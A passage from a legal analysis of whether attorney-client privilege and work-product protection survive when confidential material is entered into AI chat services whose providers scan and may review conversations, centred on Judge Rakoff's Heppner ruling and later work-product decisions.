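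The two decisions are partly compatible, because Stengart used a private account and Holmes had a much clearer warning, but they differ on whether a clear warning is enough. Under the reasoning in *Holmes*, an AI provider's terms could defeat confidentiality even if nobody opened the chat. The reasoning in *Stengart* is more helpful to AI users, but it does not fully apply to them, because a provider looking for requests about poisons has to examine the text, whereas an employer can enforce a rule against personal use by counting hours.

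### Does the risk of being read matter?

In *Gollersrud v. LPMC, LLC* (2023), the Oregon Supreme Court gave the fullest answer to the argument that using someone else's system is enough to lose the privilege. A mortgage company had subpoenaed three former employers of its opponent, David Gollersrud, for e-mails that included messages between him and his lawyers. It argued that he had accepted the risk of those employers reading them.

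The court held that Oregon law presumes lawyer-client communications to be confidential, and that an opponent must show more than a risk of disclosure to overcome that presumption. It noted that free webmail companies also reserve rights over their customers' messages, citing Google's terms as an example. If a reserved right were enough to defeat confidentiality, moving from work e-mail to a personal account would not help. The mortgage company had produced no evidence that the employers had monitoring policies or had read anything, so the messages stayed privileged. The justices left open whether such evidence would have overcome the presumption.

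Other courts are stricter. Days earlier, a federal court had ruled against an employee who wrote to her lawyer on her employer's system (Presnell on Privileges, *Personal Privileged Email on Employer's System*, 2024). But even an explicit policy does not always decide the case. When Twitter sought Elon Musk's messages from his SpaceX and Tesla accounts, both companies had told staff they had no privacy interest in work e-mail and that the companies might monitor it. The Delaware courts found Twitter's argument from those policies compelling in many ways, but upheld the privilege after Musk's side submitted affidavits.

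The burden of proof could decide many AI cases. Federal courts generally require the person claiming privilege to show that the conversation was confidential, while Oregon requires the opponent to show that it was not. A user cannot normally tell whether a reviewer opened a chat. Anthropic's tamper-proof access logs, which cover some business customers, could show this if the company agreed to produce them.

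### Stored e-mail and automated scanning

Criminal courts have also had to decide whether people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in messages that a provider can read. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable government searches, and police usually need a warrant to search something in which a person has that expectation.

In 2004 federal investigators asked an internet company to secretly keep copies of e-mails to and from Warshak, whose business they suspected of fraud. They later obtained about 27,000 messages with a subpoena and a court order, but no warrant. In *United States v. Warshak*, the Sixth Circuit held in 2010 that obtaining the messages without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment. The judges reasoned that people reasonably expect calls and letters to stay private, even though a telephone company can listen in and a mail carrier can open an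 envelope. The court still allowed the evidence because the investigators had relied in good faith on a federal statute.

The court did not think the internet company's contractual right of access to subscribers' e-mail defeated their expectation of privacy, according to Arnold & Porter's *Sixth Circuit Requires Warrants for Production* (2011). But the judges left open the possibility that a contract could do so. They suggested that the result might differ if a provider stated that it would "audit, inspect, and monitor" what users write, according to a 2026 article from the law firm site MAGLaw. AI providers' safety terms come closer to that description than an ordinary e-mail contract does.

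Earlier Supreme Court cases about bank records and dialled numbers had held that people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to extend that rule to detailed location histories. Police had obtained months of a suspect's location records from his phone companies without a warrant, and the Court held that police generally need one for such records. The case did not involve the contents of messages, but it weakens the claim that a record loses all protection because a company holds it.

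In another group of cases, the provider's software examined a file that none of its employees had opened. Google computes an image's hash value, a kind of digital fingerprint, and compares it with those of images its staff have already classified as child sexual abuse material. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), an officer opened e-mail attachments without a warrant after Google reported them because of such a match. The government relied on the private search doctrine, which lets police repeat a private party's search, provided they do not go beyond it. The Ninth Circuit held that the officer had gone beyond Google's search by looking at images that nobody at Google had opened, and it overturned the conviction.

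In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit reached the same conclusion about the private search doctrine and also held that Google's terms of service had not ended the user's expectation of privacy against the government. The court still allowed the evidence, as Bloomberg Law's *Child-Porn Image-Matching Search Flouts Constitution, Court Says* (2024) reported. The court observed that the match might have justified a warrant. A flag could therefore help police get a warrant to read a file, even if it does not let them read the file without one.

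Appeals courts now disagree about whether automated matching counts as a private search. The Fourth Circuit sided with *Wilson* and *Maher*, as Lexipol's *Your Google Drive Is Not an Open File Cabinet* explains. In July 2026 the Eleventh Circuit (2026) held that it does count, so police could open the file without a warrant if doing so revealed nothing new. The D.C. Circuit (2026) noted that Google staff sometimes confirm a match before the company reports it, while in other cases the software sends the report with no human check.

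A hash match links a file to an image that someone has already seen, whereas an AI classifier scores text that nobody has reviewed. Anyone who opens the lawyer's note about the poisoning will therefore learn far more than they could from the score, which makes the Eleventh Circuit's reasoning harder to apply to a flagged chat. But police have a stronger argument that they are only repeating a private search if a human reviewer has already read the chat.

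### Why search cases do not decide privilege

These cases help AI users who claim privilege, because they show that a conversation can stay private even though a company has the technical ability to read it. Bernstein saw a close correlation between a reasonable expectation of privacy and a reasonable belief that a lawyer and client were speaking in confidence. A judge who accepts that scanned webmail is private may find it hard to deny that scanned legal correspondence is private too.

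But the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, while a client can assert privilege against any opponent. In *Stengart*, the New Jersey Supreme Court set the constitutional standard aside because both sides were private parties. According to a post about *Maher* on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, a contract between private parties cannot define a person's rights against the state. But privilege depends on whether the client meant to keep the conversation confidential, and accepting terms that allow outsiders to read it is evidence that the client did not. The same terms of service might therefore badly damage a user's privilege claim without affecting a Fourth Amendment claim.

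A warrant can make a search lawful, but it does not remove privilege from what the police find. In Warshak's case, the defence filed separate motions against the seizure of the e-mails and the use of privileged communications. The trial judge denied the privilege motion after investigators testified that they had used no privileged material. In 2018 a federal court in Brooklyn applied the *Asia Global* questions to material the government had seized under a warrant, according to Kelley Drye's *New York Federal Court Expands Scope of Asia Global's Benchmark Test*.

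### Known monitoring and mere technical access

Statutes in New York and California provide that a message does not lose its privilege solely because it was sent by e-mail, or because people needed to deliver or facilitate it may have access to its content. California's statute also covers people involved in storing it. Bar ethics opinions had accepted ordinary unencrypted e-mail too. But the California statute did not preserve Holmes's privilege, because she knew that her employer might inspect her messages for its own purposes.

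Taken together, the cases distinguish the access a carrier has because it transmits a message from monitoring that the speaker knows about and that serves someone else's purpose. A telephone company can listen to a call because the call crosses its network. A prison records calls for security, and the calls would go through without the recording.

AI safety monitoring has features of both. The provider must process the lawyer's note to answer the question, which resembles carrying a message. A reviewer who reads the note a day later plays no part in answering the question. The provider could reply that monitoring is a condition of the service because it would not offer the model unmonitored. But a prison could make the same argument about its telephones, and that did not help Rodriguez.

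The listener also differs. The employer was the opposing party in *Stengart* and *Holmes*, and the jail in *Mejia* belonged to the government that was prosecuting Rodriguez. An AI provider usually has no stake in the user's case. That helps a claim of work-product protection more than one of attorney-client privilege, because disclosure even to a neutral outsider can waive the privilege.

### The Asia Global questions applied to AI services

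If a court asked Bernstein's four questions about the defence lawyer's conversation, the one about banned use would favour the lawyer. Holmes broke a rule simply by sending personal e-mail, but a provider's ban on helping poisoners does not forbid a lawyer to defend someone accused of poisoning, and a false flag does not turn the lawyer's question into misuse.

Notice, however, weighs against privilege. Providers disclose that they monitor conversations, and a lawyer who accepted the terms can hardly claim not to have known. A client who accepted them without reading has a better argument, since Holmes had read her handbook and Rodriguez did not dispute that he knew about the monitoring. But if courts required actual knowledge, people would be worse off for having read the terms. Courts could avoid that by treating acceptance of the terms as sufficient notice.

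The answers on monitoring and access depend on the service:

| Arrangement | Notice | Actual practice | Right of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | Against confidentiality: published terms disclose monitoring | Mixed: software scans chats, and people read only some | Against: staff may read flagged chats |
| OpenAI API with default logging | Against: published terms disclose the logs | Mixed: OpenAI stores the text, but staff may never open it | Against: OpenAI may review the logs |
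| OpenAI API with standard zero retention | Mixed: the customer knows about automated scanning | For: OpenAI gets a signal without the text | Mostly for: staff may review only images that may show child abuse |
| Claude API with zero retention | Mixed: the customer knows that a flag can lead to storage | Mixed: Anthropic stores no text unless a flag leads it to | Mixed: Anthropic may keep flagged text for up to two years |

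A consumer chat that a classifier flagged but nobody opened is the hardest case in the table. The user had notice, and the provider had a right to read the chat but did not exercise that right. Under *Holmes*, the lack of human reading would not preserve the privilege. *Mejia* supports the same result if a court treats a stored, scanned chat like a recorded call. A judge following *Gollersrud* would presume the chat was confidential and ask the opponent for evidence of more than a risk. Bernstein did not rank his four questions, so a court that adopts them still has to choose between these approaches.

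## Whether a provider's access defeats attorney-client privilege

In *Heppner*, decided in February 2026, Judge Rakoff held that a defendant's conversations with Claude were not privileged. He believed the ruling was the first of its kind in the country. The provider's access to the conversations was only one of his reasons, and the others might have been enough to decide the case.

### The 31 documents

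Bradley Heppner chaired GWG Holdings, which went bankrupt in 2022 while thousands of small investors held its bonds. In October 2025 a grand jury charged him with defrauding GWG's investors of more than $150 million. When FBI agents arrested him the next month, they searched his home and seized material that included about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude.

Heppner already had lawyers when he used Claude. He had received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of the investigation. On his own initiative, he prepared reports on defence strategy and on the arguments he might make about the facts and the law.

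Heppner's lawyers argued that the documents were privileged because he had typed in information they had given him, had made the documents to get their advice, and had later shared the contents with them. But they conceded that they "did not direct" him to use Claude. The prosecutors agreed not to inspect the documents until Rakoff ruled. They filed their motion on February 6, and Rakoff granted it from the bench on February 10, a week before issuing his written opinion. Heppner's side had no chance to file an opposing brief, according to three Milbank lawyers in *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

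### How Rakoff applied the test

Of the three requirements for attorney-client privilege, Rakoff found that Heppner's documents failed at least two and perhaps all three.

Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff held that this alone defeated the claim. Some commentators had argued that typing into Claude is more like using an online word processor than talking to someone. Rakoff replied that using a word processor does not make a document privileged either. He also quoted Ira Robbins's *Against an AI Privilege* (2025), which argues that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship". For legal advice, that means a relationship with a licensed professional who owes the client duties and can be disciplined.

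Rakoff also held that the conversations were not confidential. Heppner had shared them with a third party, Anthropic, which stated in its privacy policy that it collected users' inputs and Claude's outputs and used them for training. Anthropic also reserved the right to disclose data to others, including government regulators, and to do so in connection with a dispute even without a subpoena. Rakoff compared the case to *Mejia*, in which the prisoner knew the jail was recording his call. He also cited a recent order in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, in which the court gave little weight to users' privacy in chats that a platform keeps in the normal course of business.

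Rakoff considered the purpose of the conversations a closer question. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude so that he could talk to them. Because they had not told him to do so, Rakoff asked instead whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude itself. He noted that Claude disclaims giving such advice. When the prosecutors asked, it replied that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one. This is the weakest part of the opinion, because the test Rakoff had just stated concerned what Heppner wanted, and Claude's disclaimer is evidence of what the service offers. Someone who asks a chatbot how to answer a fraud charge may well want legal advice despite the disclaimer.

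Rakoff denied work-product protection as well, mainly because Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the documents.

### Information that was already privileged

At the hearing, Heppner's lawyers mentioned in passing that the documents included things they had told him. Rakoff wrote in a footnote that even if that information had been privileged, Heppner "waived the privilege by sharing that information with Claude and Anthropic", as he would have by sharing it with anyone else.

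This footnote matters more to lawyers than the rest of the opinion. The defence lawyer's note about the poisoning records a conversation that was privileged before the upload, so it makes no difference that the AI model is not a lawyer or disclaims legal advice. But under the footnote's reasoning, the upload probably waived that privilege, at least on a consumer service.

The waiver might also extend beyond the note. The New York City Bar Association's task force warns that waiving attorney-client privilege can expose other communications on the same subject to disclosure. The prosecution might then demand to know what else the lawyer and client said to each other about the evening of the death.

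There are several reasons not to rely heavily on the footnote. Rakoff wrote it in response to an argument the defence barely made. It also concerns a client who disclosed his own information, whereas the client in the poisoning case uploaded nothing and may not know that the lawyer did. Finally, other judges do not have to follow it. In the same opinion, Rakoff declined to follow an earlier work-product decision from his own district because it did not bind him.

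### Does the reasoning reach safety review?

Rakoff relied on Anthropic's collection of conversations, its use of them for training, and its right to disclose them. He did not discuss safety monitoring. Many business services do not train on customers' text, but their staff can read flagged conversations. Whether such a service would fail his test depends on how much weight he gave to training.

Training was probably not essential to Rakoff's ruling. He did not consider whether Heppner had opted out of training, and the Milbank lawyers in Bloomberg Government point out that providers' rights to disclose consumer chats survive an opt-out. They add that the prosecutors quoted Anthropic's consumer policy without documents showing which terms governed Heppner's account. Rakoff cited the February 2025 version, but Anthropic changed its consumer terms that August, and his opinion dates the chats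 only to 2025. An archived Anthropic policy barred training except on flagged conversations. If similar terms governed Heppner's account, the company might have been able to train on his chats only after they were flagged for safety.

On the broadest reading of the footnote, the privilege ends as soon as the text reaches the provider, even with zero data retention. In the main text, however, Rakoff wrote that the chats lacked confidentiality "not merely because" Heppner had used an outside platform but also because of the privacy policy. If the provider's access had been enough, he would not have needed to discuss the policy. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the decision narrowly, as covering documents that a non-lawyer prepared with a public tool whose terms disclaimed an expectation of privacy.

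Even a narrower reading would still count against privilege on services with human review. Rakoff was concerned that Anthropic could voluntarily give conversations to the authorities. Safety review can lead directly to such disclosure, because an employee reads the conversation and the company may then decide to call the police. Training involves no such decision about a particular user. A provider that stops training on customers' text therefore removes one of Rakoff's reasons but leaves his concern about voluntary disclosure, which is the one closest to safety monitoring.

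The Milbank lawyers come closest to addressing human review directly. Google tells consumer users not to enter confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see. The lawyers think this warning and Google's training on consumer chats are enough to waive privilege in anything a user discusses with the chatbot. A business service that lets staff read flagged conversations gives a similar warning in its terms, though staff may read far fewer conversations.

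A confidentiality clause may not preserve privilege. According to the New York City Bar Association task force, Anthropic's commercial terms treat customers' content as the customers' confidential information and require the company to take reasonable care of it. But such a clause helps only if the court sees the provider as a carrier or helper rather than an ordinary outsider. A neighbour's promise to keep quiet, for example, does not preserve privilege in a lawyer's letter shown to them. A provider whose staff cannot read the text is in a better position, since it can disclose little more than that something triggered a classifier.

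### Is a privacy policy consent?

The New York City Bar Association task force objects that Rakoff treated a notice as consent. Companies write privacy policies largely because consumer privacy laws require them to describe what they do with personal data, and users do not negotiate the terms. A company that tells users it may have to obey a court order is describing a legal limit on its promises, and a user who reads that statement has not agreed to give up confidentiality.

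This argument is persuasive for compelled disclosure, since any company that stores documents may have to produce them, including one that stores a lawyer's files. But AI providers reserve wider rights to disclose. The task force quotes an OpenAI policy that allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that it is necessary, and police referrals after safety review do not require a court order.

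The distinction between notice and consent also matters less for privilege than for privacy law. In *Mejia*, knowing about the recording was enough to defeat privilege, whether or not the prisoner agreed to it. An AI user who knows that staff may read flagged conversations is in a similar position, even if accepting the terms was not meaningful consent. The task force's argument is stronger for users who never saw the policy. The task force suggests that courts might consider how sophisticated the user was and whether they had realistic alternatives. On both factors, a lawyer would have a weaker claim to privilege than a frightened defendant without technical knowledge.

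### Comparisons with e-mail and cloud storage

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, agree that Heppner's documents were not privileged but reject Rakoff's reasoning about confidentiality. They argue that he should have stopped once he had found that Heppner was not communicating with his lawyer. They point out that Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 have terms similar to Anthropic's. If those terms defeat confidentiality, a client could lose the privilege by drafting a letter to a lawyer in an online document.

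Under one proposal, a court would consider whether the user prepared the material for a lawyer, whether it reveals privileged communications, and whether the user took reasonable steps to protect it. The proposal also cites American Bar Association guidance that lets lawyers send client information over the internet if they take reasonable care. But that guidance concerns lawyers' professional duties and does not decide when a court must recognise a privilege.

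The objection is strong against the idea that any reserved right of disclosure is enough to defeat privilege, which the Oregon Supreme Court also rejected in *Gollersrud*. It is weaker against a rule aimed at services whose staff read customers' text for the company's own purposes. E-mail also has legal protection that chatbots may lack. The Milbank lawyers writing in Bloomberg Government note that the federal Stored Communications Act limits civil subpoenas served on e-mail and storage companies, and they think consumer chatbots probably fall outside it.

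Rakoff's defenders add that an AI service engages with what people write, while a storage company only holds it. The New York City Bar Association task force, though critical of the decision, concedes that cloud storage may therefore be a poor analogy. But a magistrate judge in a Colorado work-product case reasoned that the case for privacy is arguably stronger because AI tools are designed to engage users.

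Neither inference is very strong. Answering a question about toxins involves deeper processing than storing it, but does not add a human reader. Curl and Kshirsagar also note that a legal software platform may run its document storage and its AI model on the same system with the same safeguards. It would be strange to treat a client's note as confidential when the platform stores it but not when the platform summarises it. But a court would have a practical reason to treat the two differently if staff can read flagged summaries but not stored files.

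### The risk that a model repeats private information

Langan, Herrera and Nugent offer the fullest defence of the decision in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* (2026). They argue that training makes AI services riskier than ordinary cloud software, because a model might later reproduce what a user typed. They cite a January 2026 study in which Ahmed and colleagues extracted substantial portions of copyrighted books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other commercial models. They think a statement with an unusual combination of names, places and events might be extracted in the same way, though they accept that the risk may be very small.

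The New York City Bar Association task force replies that those books appear thousands of times in the training data, whereas a client's story appears at most once. Citing forthcoming work by Robert Mahari, it reports that a passage appearing ten times is about 1,000 times more likely to be reproduced than one appearing once. The task force has the better argument on the technical point.

But the task force concedes in a footnote that this may not matter to a court. Waiver usually depends on whether the client disclosed the information to an outsider, not on whether the outsider can remember it. Showing a lawyer's letter to a banker can waive privilege even if the banker forgets what it said. Similarly, proving that a model will never repeat the poisoning story would not help much if a court treats the provider as an outsider, or if a reviewer has opened the file.

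### Is the model a tool or a listener?

Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who founded a company that makes AI software for courts, argue in *The Machine Isn't the Interlocutor* (2026) that Rakoff mistook a tool for a person. Rakoff asked whether Heppner's exchange with Claude met the requirements for privilege. McCormack and Klapper would first ask whether the information was privileged, then whether using the software waived the privilege.

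To decide whether privilege has been waived, McCormack and Klapper would ask whether the recipient might testify, might have to produce the information, or might choose to reveal it. They see no disclosure to a third party because Claude cannot testify or decide to betray a confidence. Langan and colleagues respond that McCormack and Klapper cite no authority specifically for that list. They also argue that a chatbot that remembers earlier sessions does some of what a human listener does, and that assuming only a human can be a listener begs the question.

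Curl and Kshirsagar find the opinion inconsistent because Rakoff treats Claude as software when explaining why it cannot have a professional relationship with Heppner, but as a recipient of secrets when discussing confidentiality.

Whether Claude counts as a listener matters for documents like Heppner's. Rakoff accepted that notes a client writes in confidence for a lawyer are different from those documents, and the Milbank lawyers in Bloomberg Government say courts have long protected such notes. He refused to treat Heppner's documents the same way because Heppner had first shared the equivalent with Claude. If Claude is no more a listener than a legal pad, that reason no longer applies to what Heppner wrote, though it might still apply to Claude's answers, which were not his own words. But Curl and Kshirsagar think that even a legal pad seized from his desk would probably not have been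 privileged.

The debate about the model leaves out the company that runs the monitored service. Under McCormack and Klapper's test, a flagged conversation that a reviewer has read looks much more like a disclosure to a third party than one that only software has processed. A classifier cannot testify or decide to call the police, but a reviewer could testify and the company could report the user. A court could also order the company to produce stored text. McCormack and Klapper argue that no human reads a privileged communication during training, but this does not answer an objection based on safety review.

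Robbins's argument about human relationships explains why a conversation between a user and a chatbot should not become privileged on its own, but not why an existing privilege should end when information passes through a machine. The interpreter in Friendly's *Kovel* opinion was not a licensed lawyer either. The client's relationship of trust was with the lawyer, and the interpreter helped them communicate.

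### Use that a lawyer directs

Rakoff left room for a different result when a lawyer tells the client to use an AI service. In that case, he wrote, Claude "might arguably" have worked like a highly trained professional acting as the lawyer's agent, citing *Kovel*. Those facts were not before him, so the remark is not binding.

Even if a lawyer told the client to use the service, the service would still have to keep the conversation confidential, and Rakoff did not explain how an agent could do so under the privacy policy he had just criticised. Privilege could also fail under the limits that *Ackert* put on *Kovel*. The banker in *Ackert* supplied new information, and a model that does the same, for example by identifying which toxins match the symptoms, fits the doctrine less well than one that translates a client's account.

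Curl and Kshirsagar use the example of translation to argue that the decision favours clients who can pay people instead of using software. They report that legal interpreters charge $50 to $150 an hour, and forensic accountants $300 to $500. Under *Kovel*, a defendant who talks to a lawyer through a human interpreter keeps the privilege, but Rakoff's reasoning about confidentiality might defeat it if the same defendant uses a consumer AI translator.

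### Business accounts and lawyers' own use

Rakoff also did not decide what happens under enterprise terms. The law firm Debevoise's *SDNY Rules AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected by Privilege* (2026) advises that using enterprise versions should strengthen a privilege claim but does not guarantee it. The Milbank lawyers are more certain about confidentiality, writing in Bloomberg Government that using such services would not count as disclosure to a third party under *Heppner*. This seems too strong for services that allow human review, since Rakoff's concern about voluntary disclosure could still apply. The Milbank lawyers also warn that some products sold for business or professional use, such as ChatGPT Pro, can fall under consumer privacy policies.

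Better terms would not have made Heppner's own claim succeed, because he was a non-lawyer asking a chatbot about his case, and an enterprise account would not have changed that. An employee who asks a company chatbot for legal guidance faces the same objection. The Milbank lawyers suggest that in-house counsel should control such a chatbot and receive summaries of the questions, so that it works as counsel's agent.

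The Milbank lawyers identify a difficulty for executives who have their own lawyers in a company investigation. If an executive uses the company's AI service to prepare for a meeting with a personal lawyer, the company controls the data, which puts the executive in a position similar to that of the officers in *Asia Global*. If the executive uses a consumer chatbot instead, the executive faces the problem raised in *Heppner*. They recommend that the personal lawyer provide a separate enterprise account and record the instruction to use it.

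Lawyers' own use is the least settled of these situations. A lawyer who uploads a confidential interview note is using the service to give legal advice, and the interview was already privileged. Most of Rakoff's objections therefore do not apply, and only his footnote on waiver and his view of the provider's terms remain. The New York City Bar Association task force advises lawyers to produce the terms that applied when they used the service, since a court may otherwise rely on the wrong ones. The defence lawyer would also want evidence of whether a reviewer opened the note. If no one did, a court could compare the service to an e-mail carrier. If someone did, the lawyer would have to argue that review was part of providing the service, or that the client should not lose the privilege because of an upload they never approved.

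### Later rulings and a possible appeal

Later cases have mostly concerned work product. In late November, the law firm Crowell's list of rulings on privilege and AI tools contained four cases, and only *Heppner* decided a claim of attorney-client privilege (Crowell 2026). The other three, from Michigan, Colorado and Florida, concerned material that parties had prepared for litigation. The list may be incomplete. In June, the Israeli newspaper *Globes* reported that a Texas court had protected a party's consultations with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute (Gil 2026). The Hebrew word for privilege can also cover work product, so the report does not establish that courts disagree about attorney-client privilege.

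The Second Circuit may review Rakoff's decision. A Manhattan jury convicted Heppner of four charges in May. Kelly (2026) reports in *GWG's Heppner hires Puff Daddy's attorneys as criminal sentencing looms* that in October the court postponed his sentencing without setting a new date, and that he plans to appeal. If he challenges the privilege ruling, the appeals court could uphold it because Claude is not a lawyer, without deciding whether Anthropic's access to the conversations mattered.

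## Whether AI use waives work-product protection

Heppner's lawyers also claimed work-product protection for the 31 documents. Anthropic's access was less of a threat to this claim than to the privilege claim, because showing work product to a neutral outsider does not usually end the protection. Rakoff rejected the work-product claim for a reason other than Anthropic's access, and most of the other trial courts that considered AI chats in 2026 were more willing to protect them.

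### Why Heppner's claim failed

Rakoff was willing to assume that Heppner had made the documents because he expected litigation, but denied them protection because they were not "prepared by or at the behest of counsel" and did not reflect his lawyers' strategy. Heppner's lawyers had conceded both points, saying that the documents later affected their strategy but did not reflect it when he wrote them.

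Rakoff believed the work-product doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking. On that view, a client's papers qualify only if the client made them as the lawyer's agent or if they would reveal the lawyer's thinking. Heppner's lawyers cited *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), in which a magistrate judge let a plaintiff withhold messages she had prepared for litigation without requiring her to show that a lawyer had directed the work. Rakoff thought that decision undermined the doctrine's purpose. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls his rejection of the work-product claim surprising.

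Rakoff found that work-product protection never applied, so he did not decide whether Heppner had waived it by typing into Claude. His footnote on waiver concerned attorney-client privilege. The law firm Foley nevertheless describes *Heppner* as holding that sharing material with an AI tool waives work-product protection. That reading makes the courts look more divided about providers' access than they are.

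### Chats by people without lawyers

Sohyon Warner, a pro se litigant (one without a lawyer), was suing the company Gilbarco for race discrimination. Gilbarco asked the court to make her hand over everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit, arguing that she had waived any work-product protection by using ChatGPT.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti (2026) denied Gilbarco's motion on the same day that Rakoff ruled against Heppner from the bench. Magistrate judges handle much of the pretrial work in federal courts, and district judges can review their orders. Patti gave several independent reasons: Gilbarco had filed the motion 18 days after the deadline for discovery (the pretrial exchange of evidence), the material was at best marginally relevant, and Rule 26(b)(3) protected what Warner had prepared for her own case.

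Patti held that the holder waives work-product protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way that makes it likely to reach one. He added that ChatGPT and similar programs "are tools, not persons, even if they may have administrators somewhere in the background". He did not address what those administrators could read.

National Law Review's *Everything’s Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (2026) objects that calling ChatGPT a tool ignores how the service works, since it sends text to a company that can store and reuse it, which a word processor need not do. But Patti could have reached the same result without calling ChatGPT a tool, because a reviewer at OpenAI was not Warner's adversary and had no evident reason to contact Gilbarco.

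Archie Morgan, a former manager, was suing V2X for discrimination and retaliation, also without a lawyer. V2X wanted to know which AI tool he used so it could check whether its confidential information was safe, but it did not ask for his chats. Morgan replied that his choice of tool was itself work product.

In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026) held that Rule 26(b)(3) covers a pro se litigant's use of AI. The rule protects material prepared by a "party", and its drafters amended it in 1970 because some courts were protecting only lawyers' work. She also thought that requiring a lawyer's involvement would further disadvantage people who cannot afford one.

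Dominguez Braswell accepted that popular AI services collect users' data for training and other purposes, but she gave two reasons why this does not automatically waive work-product protection. First, people can reasonably expect some privacy in text that passes through a company's systems, a principle she drew from *Warshak* and *Carpenter*. Second, although using AI technically discloses information to a third party, an adversary is very unlikely to get that information "absent some legal process to compel it".

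That exception for legal process need not undermine her argument. An opponent can always send the provider a subpoena, but work-product protection gives a court a reason to block it. If the mere possibility of a subpoena waived the protection, papers stored in a commercial warehouse would lose their protection too.

In her view, a pro se litigant's opinions get only the ordinary protection of Rule 26(b)(3), and the extra protection for opinions belongs to lawyers and other representatives. An opponent with a substantial need might therefore obtain more of Morgan's chats than of a lawyer's. Patti seems to have been more generous, because he approvingly quoted Warner's argument that her thinking deserved the extra protection.

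V2X wanted only the name of the tool, so Dominguez Braswell did not have to decide much of what she wrote about chats. Other judges have still relied on it. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* reports that the court in *Tym v. Cerno* adopted her reasoning "at this time and for this case only". The court held that if the plaintiff had used AI to prepare his filings, those exchanges would be work product.

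A New York state case tested whether the reasoning holds when the subpoena goes to the AI provider. John Recchio was defending himself in a dispute over a lending company. His opponents subpoenaed OpenAI for the prompts, uploads and outputs behind his court filings and his messages to them. They also wanted every exchange that referred to them, the company or the case.

In *Assini v Hayward*, Judge Rhonda Fischer (2026) quashed the subpoena, so OpenAI did not have to produce anything unless the court later ordered it to. She found *Morgan* more persuasive than *Heppner* and adopted Dominguez Braswell's view that users can expect some confidentiality even though they know a company collects and stores what they type. Her ruling shows that work-product protection can cover a provider's copy of a chat as well as the user's own.

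New York's rule protects only material prepared solely for litigation, and the person claiming protection must prove that it applies. In her decision, Fischer did not explain how Recchio had proved this for each kind of material in the subpoena. She also warned him that he could face sanctions if he kept using AI in ways that frustrated the litigation.

### A company with lawyers

The Texas ruling that *Globes* reported in June appears to be *Tate Group v. Legacy*, which concerned work product rather than attorney-client privilege. Kris Tate, who was not a lawyer, ran Tate Group Automotive, the plaintiff in a business dispute. The company's lawyers withheld his conversations with ChatGPT as work product. The defendants argued that a non-lawyer's chats with an AI tool could not be work product and that using the tool had waived any protection.

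Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court read the conversations privately and protected most of them. According to National Law Review, he relied on a Texas rule covering material prepared "by or for a party" in anticipation of litigation, whether or not a lawyer created it. He ordered the company to produce a few pages that were not work product. On waiver, he agreed with *Warner* and *Morgan* that giving material to ChatGPT does not disclose it to an adversary, and he expressly rejected the defendants' reliance on *Heppner*.

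Dorfman issued the ruling as a brief minute entry that was not meant to be final, so The Texas Lawbook treats it as a sign of the court's approach rather than a settled rule.

### Differences of fact and of principle

Dominguez Braswell distinguished *Heppner* because it was a criminal case, while Morgan's was civil and governed by Rule 26(b)(3). Morgan also represented himself, whereas Heppner had lawyers but acted independently of them.

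The difference between civil and criminal cases matters because the civil rule expressly protects a party's own material, but that difference does not fully explain the disagreement. *Shih* was a civil case, and Rakoff still thought it was wrong to protect material that no lawyer had prepared or directed. He might therefore have rejected a similar claim in a civil suit, although the wording of Rule 26(b)(3) would have been a strong argument against him.

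Whether the user has a lawyer may matter more. Even on Rakoff's view that the doctrine protects an advocate's preparation, a court could protect Warner, Morgan and Recchio because each was doing an advocate's job. Baker Donelson treats having a lawyer as the critical distinction in the cases, but that does not explain *Tate Group*, where Dorfman protected Tate's chats even though his company had lawyers.

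Rakoff and Dorfman disagree about whether work-product protection exists for the lawyer's thinking or for anyone's preparation of a case. A federal court in Florida has since taken Dorfman's side. According to Crowell, the court held in *Fontainebleau v. Boteach* (October 2026) that Rule 26(b)(3) can cover a party's AI chats even if no lawyer directed them.

Rakoff and Dominguez Braswell also disagree about how much privacy AI users can reasonably expect. Their results can still be compatible, because a chat could be not confidential enough for attorney-client privilege but still be work product, as Sanmina's memos were.

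These are all trial-court decisions, so other courts do not have to follow them. If the Second Circuit hears Heppner's appeal, it could be the first appeals court to decide whether a client's own AI research can be work product.

### If a reviewer reads the chat

None of these courts considered a chat that a classifier had flagged and a provider's employee had read. In an ordinary civil suit, the employee's reading alone should not waive work-product protection, because the employee, like Dow's auditor in *Deloitte*, is not an adversary.

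Waiver is harder to rule out in a criminal case because the adversary is the government, and AI providers sometimes report users to the police. The lawyer defending the accused poisoner still has a stronger claim to protection than Heppner did. The lawyer wrote the questions about toxins for a trial, so Rakoff's objection does not apply. The questions also reveal the lawyer's theories, which courts protect most strongly.

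The prosecution would have to argue that using a monitored service made the questions substantially more likely to reach it. It could point to terms that let the provider report a conversation without a subpoena. The lawyer could answer that such reports are meant for threats, and that nobody preparing a defence would expect one. The lawyer's argument seems stronger, because a mistaken report is closer to a leak than to a decision to inform the prosecution.

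Whether AI use waives protection could depend on the provider's terms. Dow could expect its auditor to keep the documents confidential, but a lawyer could hardly expect the same of a company that reserves the right to disclose chats in connection with disputes, as Anthropic did in the policy Rakoff cited. A contract under which the provider's staff never see the text would remove most of the risk of waiver.

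### The protective order in Morgan

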